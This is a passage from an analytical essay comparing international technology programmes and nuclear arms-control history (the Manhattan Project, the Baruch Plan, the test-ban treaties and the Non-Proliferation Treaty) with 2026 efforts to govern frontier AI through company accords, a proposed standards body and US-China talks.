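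Britain's bomb programme supports the scientists' view. The government decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet test. The United States had stopped sharing nuclear technology with Britain after the war, but British scientists had worked openly inside the Manhattan Project and knew far more than spies could smuggle out. Knowledge was evidently not the main limit on how fast a country could build a bomb, so secrecy about designs probably extended the American lead less than did the time needed to find uranium, build reactors and train staff.

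### Later programmes compared

CERN is the most encouraging example of a programme with many members moving quickly. Twelve European states signed its convention in July 1953. Its first accelerator, the Synchrocyclotron, started in August 1957, and its much larger Proton Synchrotron reached full energy in November 1959.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a discouraging example of a programme with broad membership. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international fusion project to President Reagan in November 1985, but ITER's seven members (the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea) did not sign the treaty to build it until November 2006. They originally hoped to start the reactor in 2016. Under the schedule ITER's managers presented in 2024, research will start in 2034, and the reactor will first use deuterium-tritium, the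 fuel for a power plant, in 2039.

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a plan to read the human genetic sequence within 15 years. Centres in six countries took part. In 1998 a new American company, Celera, announced that it would read the sequence in three years. The rivals announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished its more complete version in April 2003.

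Operation Warp Speed was the US government's programme to develop and manufacture Covid vaccines. It began in May 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December.

| Programme | Who made the main decisions | Money | Urgency | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A few US officials, with British consent on some matters | Nearly $2 billion | War and fear of a German bomb | 2 years 11 months from the army's takeover to the first test |
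| CERN's Proton Synchrotron | 12 states with one vote each | Cash from members, according to national income | Scientific competition | 6 years 4 months from convention to full energy |
| ITER | Seven members | More than €20 billion, mostly paid in components | Low | 21 years from proposal to treaty; 49 to research on the 2024 schedule |
| Human Genome Project | Public agencies, charities and research centres | About $3 billion | Low until 1998, then a race | 9 years 8 months to a draft; 12½ years to completion |
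| Celera | One company | About $300 million | Commercial race | About 2 years to a draft |
| Operation Warp Speed | US government, with companies under contract | About $10 billion at first, and more later | Pandemic | 7 months to the first authorised vaccine |

The three programmes under the narrowest control were the fastest, but all three had other advantages. The Manhattan Project had wartime urgency and enormous resources. Warp Speed had both, as well as more developed science, because researchers had worked for years on messenger-RNA vaccines and earlier coronaviruses. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, four months before the programme began. Pfizer and the German company BioNTech developed the first Covid-19 vaccine that American regulators authorised. Pfizer took no development money from Warp Speed, although it had a large advance order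 from the US government.

Celera started eight years after the public project and had much faster machines. It also used the public project's data, so its two years don't show how long a company would have needed alone. Competition from Celera made the public project bring forward its own draft. The public project's membership changed little at that point, so the example is better evidence for the effect of urgency than for the effect of limiting membership.

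ITER was at a disadvantage for reasons other than the size of its membership. Nobody has ever built a fusion reactor like it, and no member expected disaster if it came late. There are only six programmes to compare, and they differ in urgency, money and readiness as well as membership, so no comparison can isolate the effect of membership.

Closer matches do not clearly favour a small membership. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States built an accelerator much like CERN's Proton Synchrotron and started it in July 1960, eight months after CERN's. American physicists had shared the central idea, a new way of focusing the beam, with CERN's designers in 1952. The British and American bomb programmes were both under narrow national control. Although Britain knew from the start that a bomb would work, its programme took nearly twice as long from the decision in 1947 as the American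 one took from the army's takeover. These pairs are also imperfect matches, but they show that a programme with more members need not be slower and that one with few members may be slow.

### Procurement, vetoes and division of work

ITER's members supply most of their contributions as components rather than cash, so that each country's industry learns to make them. Six members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets. Europe and South Korea shared the work of making the vacuum vessel's nine sections, which have to fit together very precisely. The joints on the first sections did not match the design closely enough, and repairs added to the delay. CERN mostly took cash from its members and bought equipment through competitive bidding.

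The difference suggests that promising each member a share of the manufacturing delays a joint programme more than having many members does. MacAskill's proposed AGI project would avoid some of this delay by hiring companies, if its members did not insist on contracts for their own firms.

Vetoes can also delay a programme before any work begins. ITER's members spent about 18 months deadlocked over whether to build the reactor in France or Japan. Japan gave way in June 2005 in return for a larger share of contracts and staff posts. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock predicted such bargaining in groups that cannot act without a particular member's consent. CERN's council decides most questions by majority vote, so a single government usually cannot block a decision. For an international AI project, the voting rule may therefore affect speed more than the number of members does, at least once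 the members have agreed on a site and a budget.

How easily a programme can divide its work depends on the task. Genome centres could each read a different stretch of DNA, and from 1996 they aimed to publish their results within 24 hours. Scientists had to work together at Los Alamos because a change to one part of the bomb could affect all the others. In AI, the 3 to 10 research programmes that Juijn and colleagues propose could probably run in separate countries, much as the genome centres did. A single large training run would be harder to divide, and partners who kept their methods secret from one another would risk repeating the delays that Szilard described.

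## Did exclusion cost the chance to control nuclear weapons after 1945?

The United States built its atomic bomb without telling the Soviet Union, its ally against Germany, and after the war it stopped sharing nuclear technology with Britain. Some of the scientists and officials who knew about the bomb warned that this secrecy would set off an arms race, and wanted an agreement with the Soviet Union before one began. The American government proposed international control in 1946, but the talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. People still disagree about whether an earlier or more generous offer could have prevented the arms race.

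### Bohr's proposal and the Hyde Park memorandum

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. He urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiations on the international control of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises the memorandum he prepared for Roosevelt. Bohr expected an arms race after the war and thought only international control could prevent it. He called for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security".

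The case for approaching Moscow so early was that the United States didn't yet have a bomb and was still fighting alongside the Soviet Union. An offer made then would not have looked like a threat, and Soviet leaders would have learned of the weapon from their allies instead of discovering that their allies had hidden it. But Bohr did not explain how control would work. He proposed no system of inspection and did not say what should happen to existing factories, weapons or uranium. He was asking for a conversation, which the two governments could have started without committing themselves to a plan.

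Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, on 18 September 1944. In their memorandum, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they turned down the suggestion that "the world should be informed", a much broader proposal than Bohr's. They promised that the United States and Britain would keep working together on atomic energy after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

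Some of their own officials disagreed. Vannevar Bush wrote in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet. Two days later, in another memorandum to Conant, Bush argued that complete scientific exchange among all countries would make a secret arms race much less likely. He and James Conant, another senior science official, then advised Secretary of War Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share the science but keep manufacturing and military details secret.

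Keeping the bomb project secret from Moscow also achieved less than Churchill and Roosevelt hoped. Stalin had known about British research on the bomb since September 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), so telling him that the project existed would have revealed little. Because he already knew, he could also see that his allies were hiding it from him.

### Two warnings in 1945

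In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists led by the Nobel laureate James Franck tried to persuade the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (1945) argued that the Soviet Union would have good reason to want an agreement to control nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war would threaten Leningrad and the new Soviet industrial sites in the Urals and Siberia. It concluded that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent an agreement (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

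If distrust was the only obstacle, how the United States first revealed the bomb would matter a great deal. The committee thought a surprise attack would lose the country public support around the world, start an arms race and make an agreement harder to reach, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (2020) recounts. The committee recommended demonstrating the bomb to Japan first. The government ignored this advice, and project officials inked out some sentences in every copy of the committee's report.

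The weakest part of the committee's argument was its assumption that Soviet leaders wanted an agreement. If they wanted their own bomb whatever the Americans did, a demonstration would not have changed their minds, though it might have preserved more goodwill elsewhere.

Stimson reached a similar view three months later. In December 1944 he had told Roosevelt to give the Soviet Union no atomic information without a "real quid pro quo", such as freer domestic rule. By September 1945 he had decided that such a demand would only cause resentment. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued that if the United States went on negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb.

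Stimson wanted the United States to offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. The United States would also impound its existing bombs if all three countries agreed never to use one unless all three consented. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. Stimson admitted that the approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring forward a Soviet bomb a little. He guessed that the Soviet Union would need four to twenty years to learn how to produce a bomb, and it tested one just under four years after he wrote.

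Stimson's proposal was an early example of staged inclusion. The United States would consult Britain, approach Moscow directly, then bring in France and China, and finally place the agreement under the United Nations. He considered this order the most important point because he thought the Soviet government would not take a proposal from many small nations seriously. His plan would have put speed and Soviet agreement ahead of giving every country a say.

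He had not worked out how anyone would detect or punish cheating, and his memorandum confused the Cabinet. Some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb, though according to a memorandum in the State Department's files, he had not recommended revealing how to make one. Consulting the American public might not have helped him either. In polls that September, about 70% of respondents opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, though 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long.

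### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

Secretary of State James Byrnes discussed the control of nuclear weapons with the Soviet government in Moscow in December 1945, after agreeing an approach with Britain and Canada. The Soviet government accepted a United Nations commission on atomic energy but insisted that it report on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By keeping the talks small, Byrnes alienated people whose support he needed. He offended France by leaving it out of the Moscow meeting, and several sceptical members of Congress whom he had not consulted then worked against his policy.

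Byrnes then asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position. Acheson's committee handed much of the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Robert Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and shaped the result, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of March 1946.

The consultants believed that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to judge whether each government-owned uranium plant was making fuel for electricity or material for bombs. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own every uranium mine and every plant that could produce bomb material. No government could legally own such a plant, so finding one in national hands would be a warning in itself, without proof of what the government intended.

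The authority would also run centres for research, including on weapons, so that its scientists would know about new dangers. It would supply safer material to national power stations and license and inspect them. Its own plants would be spread across several countries, so if one government seized those on its territory, others would still have plants on theirs and some time to respond. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the security the consultants promised lay in averting a surprise attack. They did not claim that the plan would make nuclear war impossible.

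The plan was technically flawed because it relied on "denaturing", mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it useless for bombs. The consultants conceded that a country could reverse this with a large effort, and other scientists soon criticised them for relying on it. Denaturing never worked as they hoped. Without it, many of the power stations that the plan left to national governments would have held material usable in bombs, and the authority would have had to control far more of the industry.

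The plan also let the United States keep its bombs until late in the transition and set no date for it to stop making new ones. It included no provisions for punishment, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the proposed international authority but demanded that violators be punished swiftly and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats this as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe count others, including an early survey of Soviet uranium resources and a larger role for private companies in mining and refining. They say the survey would have put the Soviet Union at a great disadvantage, because the United States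 did not have to reveal anything comparable at that stage.

This survey gave the United States what Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden veto, because the country could locate Soviet uranium and then abandon the process. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both at once.

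Wallace also thought the quarrel over the Security Council veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it, by war if necessary, whatever the Security Council decided. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. They were probably right about violations serious enough to lead to war. The veto could have mattered more for smaller breaches, because a government that might hesitate to fight over a late report could still support a fine or a suspension. But Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that it was hard for him to drop the demand.

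Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, called for a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months. Countries would punish violations under their own laws, and the veto would remain. The two sides disagreed mainly about who should take the first risk.

| Proposal | Early steps | When the United States would lose its bombs | Punishment for violators |
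|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson | All three powers stop work on bombs | It would impound them once the three agreed terms | Not specified |
| Acheson-Lilienthal | Both sides release information in stages | At the end of the transition | Not specified |
| Baruch | Survey of Soviet uranium resources | Late in the process | Swift penalties without a veto |
| Gromyko | A ban on making, holding and using bombs | Within three months | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

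The Soviet position shifted that autumn, at least on paper. In October, one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers warned that the delegation seemed to oppose any kind of verification. In November, Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but he wanted the inspection bodies to operate within the Security Council system, where he could block them.

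At the end of December, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The ten votes were not enough to secure the plan, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. For this kind of agreement, the consent of the country most likely to build a bomb mattered more than the number of countries in favour.

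### How secrecy misled the Americans

American negotiators could ask for a lot because they expected their monopoly to last. From November 1945, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence came partly from a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. By his account, this had given the United States and its partners 97% of world output by December. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought that the Soviet Union could find enough ore much sooner. Groves's secrecy rules kept them from making their case widely, and the public assumed that Groves had the best estimate because he knew the most secrets.

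Truman relied on Groves's estimate, so compartmentalisation had left the United States badly wrong about the length of its lead. A government that expects a lead of twenty years will see little need to make concessions quickly, whereas one that expects four might bargain harder for an agreement while it still has something to offer.

Officials did not know how many bombs they had, either. In January 1946 military planners assumed they could use 196 bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the real number in 1947.

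When the talks failed, some Americans wanted to preserve the monopoly by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Several generals favoured preventive war. But even while it alone had the bomb, the United States had no safe way to stop others from building one. The public was tired of fighting, the military had little idea where the Soviet facilities were, and an attack would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

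### Cutting off Britain

Britain is a test case for the effects of excluding an ally from a programme. In the second point of the Hyde Park memorandum, the United States had promised Britain full collaboration on atomic energy after the war, for military and commercial purposes, until both governments agreed to end it. Hardly anyone in Washington knew of the promise. Stimson, whose department ran the Manhattan Project, had to ask a British minister for a copy of the memorandum, and Churchill sent him a photograph of it.

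Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. It created a civilian commission to run the American programme, and its secrecy rules ended the exchange of weapons information with Britain. Congress had passed the Act without knowing about the Quebec Agreement, which its members learned of only in 1947. Truman had not known of the wartime promises when he took office, and he ignored them after he found out.

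Britain did not publicly oppose American policy in response, and it was one of the ten countries that voted for the Baruch report that December. But the following month its government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. Britain and the United States resumed nuclear cooperation under a defence agreement signed in 1958, more than five years after Britain became a nuclear power.

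The Act was probably not the only cause of the British bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Britain restarted its own project after the bombing of Hiroshima, a year before Congress passed the Act. Some British leaders would have wanted a national weapon even if the Americans had kept their promise. But if the Act was meant to limit the number of nuclear powers, it failed with Britain, the country that sharing would most easily have satisfied. The damage to the alliance was easier to repair, because the two governments still had a common enemy and many other reasons to work together. The Soviet Union had much less reason to forgive its exclusion.

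### Would Stalin have built the bomb anyway?

Some evidence supports people who blame American secrecy. In *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb*, Bernstein (1975) shows that Roosevelt sought from the start to keep the project secret from the Soviet Union as well as Germany. In August 1945, the month of Hiroshima, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb, much as the Franck committee had feared. Soviet officials also had some reason to mistrust the American plan, because the United States and its allies had most of the votes in the UN. The Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn wrote in 1946 that an international control body would probably be American in practice.

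In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes Soviet documents that support the opposite view. They include cables in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, carefully edited their disarmament proposals. In his view, they were trying to deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly while the Soviet bomb programme continued, and the editing is not a sign that they expected or wanted an agreement. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides privately that his country wanted to follow its own policies without "interference or control from the outside".

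Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. His testimony carries weight because he took part, but the delay weakens it, and he may have been justifying the policy he had defended. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons. This leaves some room for the other side's argument, since it suggests that Stalin's decision rested partly on what he expected the Americans to do.

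The Soviet evidence makes it unlikely that a better plan in 1946 would have worked. The crash programme was already under way, and Stalin strongly opposed letting foreigners inspect Soviet territory. Removing the clause about the veto or delaying the uranium survey would have made the American offer fairer without solving either problem.

Bohr's proposal is harder to judge because it came before Hiroshima and nobody tried it. The cables from 1946 cannot show how Stalin would have answered an ally in 1944. Success still seems doubtful, because his government had long been secretive for reasons unrelated to the bomb, and openness might have threatened its hold on power. A friendly approach might have made him less suspicious, but it is hard to imagine him admitting inspectors.

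Approaching Moscow might still have been worthwhile with only a small chance of success. Suppose a failed approach would have brought the Soviet bomb forward by 6 months, and an agreement would have delayed it by 10 years. The expected delay would then have outweighed the expected acceleration if the chance of success was above about 5% (6 / 126). These figures are invented, and they leave out the case American officials feared most, in which the United States disarmed while the Soviet Union secretly continued its weapons program. If that was a serious possibility, the chance of a reliable agreement would have had to be much higher to justify the approach. A preliminary conversation of the kind Bohr wanted carried less of this risk because it did not require anyone to disarm.

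A more modest agreement might have had a better chance. Both the Baruch and Gromyko plans sought to eliminate national nuclear arsenals, so their failure does not rule out a limit on the number of bombs the United States and the Soviet Union built. Their combined stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and even a loose limit could have prevented some of that growth. The only direct evidence is discouraging, since Soviet delegates were instructed in November 1948 that quotas on atomic production would be of no use without a ban on the weapons themselves. But relations were much worse by then than in 1945.

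### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure of the Baruch Plan was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to prevent an agreement. Better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have saved it. They can imagine success only under very different conditions, such as Stalin dying early and more accommodating Soviet leaders succeeding him, or two countries having roughly equal military strength.

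They identify an obstacle that would have remained even with more goodwill. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where the Soviet Union's mines and plants were, which would have helped it plan an attack. Inviting more countries to the talks does not remove this problem. Technology that could confirm compliance without revealing targets would help, as would weapons that could survive an attack, because a country would then have less to lose by revealing where they were.

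Zaidi and Dafoe are more hopeful that radical ideas can win political support. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, had officially proposed giving it up to an international authority. Scientists and public fear of another war had helped make this possible. But much of the support was shallow. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions, and Truman lost interest as relations with Moscow worsened. Campaigners who win official backing for a treaty may therefore have only a short time to use it.

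They consider secrecy mostly harmful to cooperation, because it let officials like Groves win arguments by claiming to know more than their critics. But they also note that secret talks can let leaders make concessions that a hostile public would punish. This was probably a real concern in 1945, when 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret. Bohr's approach would have relied on such secrecy, since he wanted to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before the public knew of it.

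Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into one historical case, because a single large shock could have changed the result and historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones. They therefore put more weight on how officials formed their beliefs than on the outcome. Groves's mistaken forecast is a good example of this, because the same thing could happen in any programme where one person controls the information others need to check an estimate.

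They also list several ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Private companies are developing AI, the knowledge is more widespread, and dangerous work is harder to see from outside. The authority Acheson and Lilienthal proposed would have had to take over the plants of essentially one country in 1946. An equivalent for AI would have to take over an industry that already serves customers around the world and whose owners would have a great deal to lose.

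## Do small groups agree on rules sooner, and do those rules hold?

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments gave up on international ownership of nuclear plants and negotiated narrower rules. Three governments negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, two powers drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and a conference of about 60 countries worked on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Time to agreement, coverage and durability need to be assessed separately, because a treaty can be agreed quickly without the countries that matter most, or cover nearly every country and never take effect.

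### Ten days in Moscow

Even with only three governments involved, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been trying to agree a nuclear test ban since October 1958 when, in July 1963, their negotiators took ten days to agree a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The earlier talks had stalled over inspections. Seismographs could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit suspicious sites. By 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

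The negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the treaty and banned only the kinds that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also made both sides more eager to agree. The group was just as small during the five years of failure, so its size can't explain the sudden success. A rule that needed no inspectors probably mattered more.

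The treaty took effect that October, once the three founders had ratified it, and more than 100 countries soon signed. Most had no nuclear weapons programme and gave up nothing by joining. France and China, which did have programmes, refused to join because they saw the treaty as a way for the founders to keep their lead. They carried out about 70 atmospheric tests after 1963, compared with more than 450 by the founders before then.

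The rule eventually influenced France and China, although neither signed. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over the fallout, and France moved its tests underground after 1974. China held its last atmospheric test in 1980. The founders have kept to the ban, which was easy because they could go on testing underground. The United States exploded more nuclear devices after the treaty than before it.

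### A treaty drafted by two powers

The United States and the Soviet Union took about three years to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They presented identical drafts to an 18-nation disarmament committee in August 1967, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Countries without nuclear weapons won some changes, including a commitment to negotiate on disarmament and an initial term of 25 years. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

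The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and the five countries' promise to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith". Many countries also joined because their neighbours were joining. A country that fears its neighbour's bomb has less need of its own if inspectors are checking both.

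About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but France and China did not join until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so four of the nine nuclear-armed countries are outside the treaty. Even so, nine is far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American and Soviet protection also gave many allies a reason to do without their own bombs.

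Members extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, but resentment of it has also lasted. India has long called its division of countries into permitted and forbidden nuclear powers discriminatory. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, largely because they were frustrated by the slow pace of disarmament. No nuclear-armed country has joined it. The older treaty's rules, which two powers wrote mainly for others, have therefore lasted more than half a century, though most members have not come to see them as fair.

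### Blocked in Geneva

In January 1994, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, began negotiating a nuclear test ban that would also cover underground tests. India blocked the text in August 1996, objecting that the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and could not take effect without India's ratification. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September by 158 votes to 3.

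The large conference took about two years and eight months to negotiate and adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, roughly as long as two powers and a committee had needed for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The delay came afterwards, because the test-ban treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries with nuclear reactors or research programmes have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

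The Partial Test Ban needed ratification by only its three founders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed three named governments and any 40 others, so no country outside the three could block it alone. The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries, which gives each of them the hold-out power that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described. The list was long because a test ban that left out India or Pakistan would not have covered the countries most likely to test. Some of the 44 have not ratified, so the treaty has not entered into force.

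Governments have mostly behaved as if the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force, although it is not. In the 25 years after it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear tests. The signatories also pay for a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. A broad agreement can therefore change behaviour before it becomes law, though a government that resumed testing would not be breaking a treaty in force.

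### Six companies and a one-page accord

No treaty covered frontier AI in 2026, but several small groups tried to write rules for it. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). They signed it only 17 days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development.

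Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control in the one-page accord. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should also assess it, and an independent board committee should oversee everything. The accord is not legally enforceable. All six signatories are American companies. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

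The companies could agree quickly because they left most of the difficult questions open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no common method of testing. Two auditors could therefore apply different tests to similar models and both report that the controls work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said it showed that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

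The signatories added deadlines when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" for their board committees to review compliance by the end of January. The auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. If the companies keep to this timetable, they will set the accord's first minimum standards four months after signing it, which is a fairer measure of their speed than the 17 days.

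Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This could produce shared standards sooner than a new institution would. But companies that write their own standards and hire their own auditors will be tempted to make both lenient. The accord mentions that its measures might later become laws or regulations, which would reduce this temptation more than another voluntary deadline would.

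### A standards body or a cartel

Three of the six companies had already been discussing something more permanent. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

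Hassabis modelled his proposed AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a government agency must approve its rules. Without a similar law, AI companies could refuse to join a voluntary body, or could leave it after a bad test result, and no public official could reject a rule that favoured the body's founders.

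Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, had accused the leading American laboratories two days earlier of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these laboratories, so both he and they have an interest in who sets the rules.

A shared test could hurt smaller competitors even if its designers meant well. In an invented example, if testing a model cost $20 million, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the test, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. The founders could reduce this effect by charging companies according to revenue and exempting models too weak to be dangerous. They could also give smaller developers and independent experts some of the votes on which tests to require, which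 would address more of Gomez's complaint than a discount would.

The accusation that a small group has formed a cartel is strongest when its rules limit competition without reducing danger. It is weaker when the group shares a test for a dangerous ability, such as designing a virus, because a model with that ability is no safer if a small company releases it than if a large one does. Even then, outsiders need some way to check that the group's founders apply the test equally to themselves.

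### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are a group of only two, but they have moved slowly. Their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After another meeting in Washington in September, they announced a formal dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

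Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what kind of incident would be serious enough for a warning, or what a warning would contain. In mid-November, six months after the May agreement, the channel had still not begun operating. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their own hotline in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August. The Cuban crisis had just shown them how dangerous slow messages could be.

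Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the understanding President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA found no mention of the new agreement Bessent described in any written statement from the talks. China said in its published account that AI should remain under human control but named no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

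The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation and as human involvement. They could let a commander approve a whole campaign and leave software to choose each target, or they could require a commander to approve every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be harder than it was for the Partial Test Ban, because aircraft and ground stations can detect fallout from an atmospheric explosion but not whether a person or a program ordered an attack.

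Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, a significant change for a president who had long opposed restrictions. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of their content, timetable or application. On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting and agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

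The work of officials may achieve more than the leaders' statements. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help them agree later on what a dangerous model is, and it would not require either side to trust the other's promises. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

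### Clubs without the main rival

The United States has moved faster with friendly countries. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare minerals. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign. Ten more partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Joining was easy because the founding declaration was not binding.

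On 15 November the State Department announced a more specific agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. Its signatories are the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They say they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect ports, energy systems and computer networks. The declaration has so far attracted fewer countries than Pax Silica. Most Pax Silica members have not signed it, including the Netherlands, the home of ASML.

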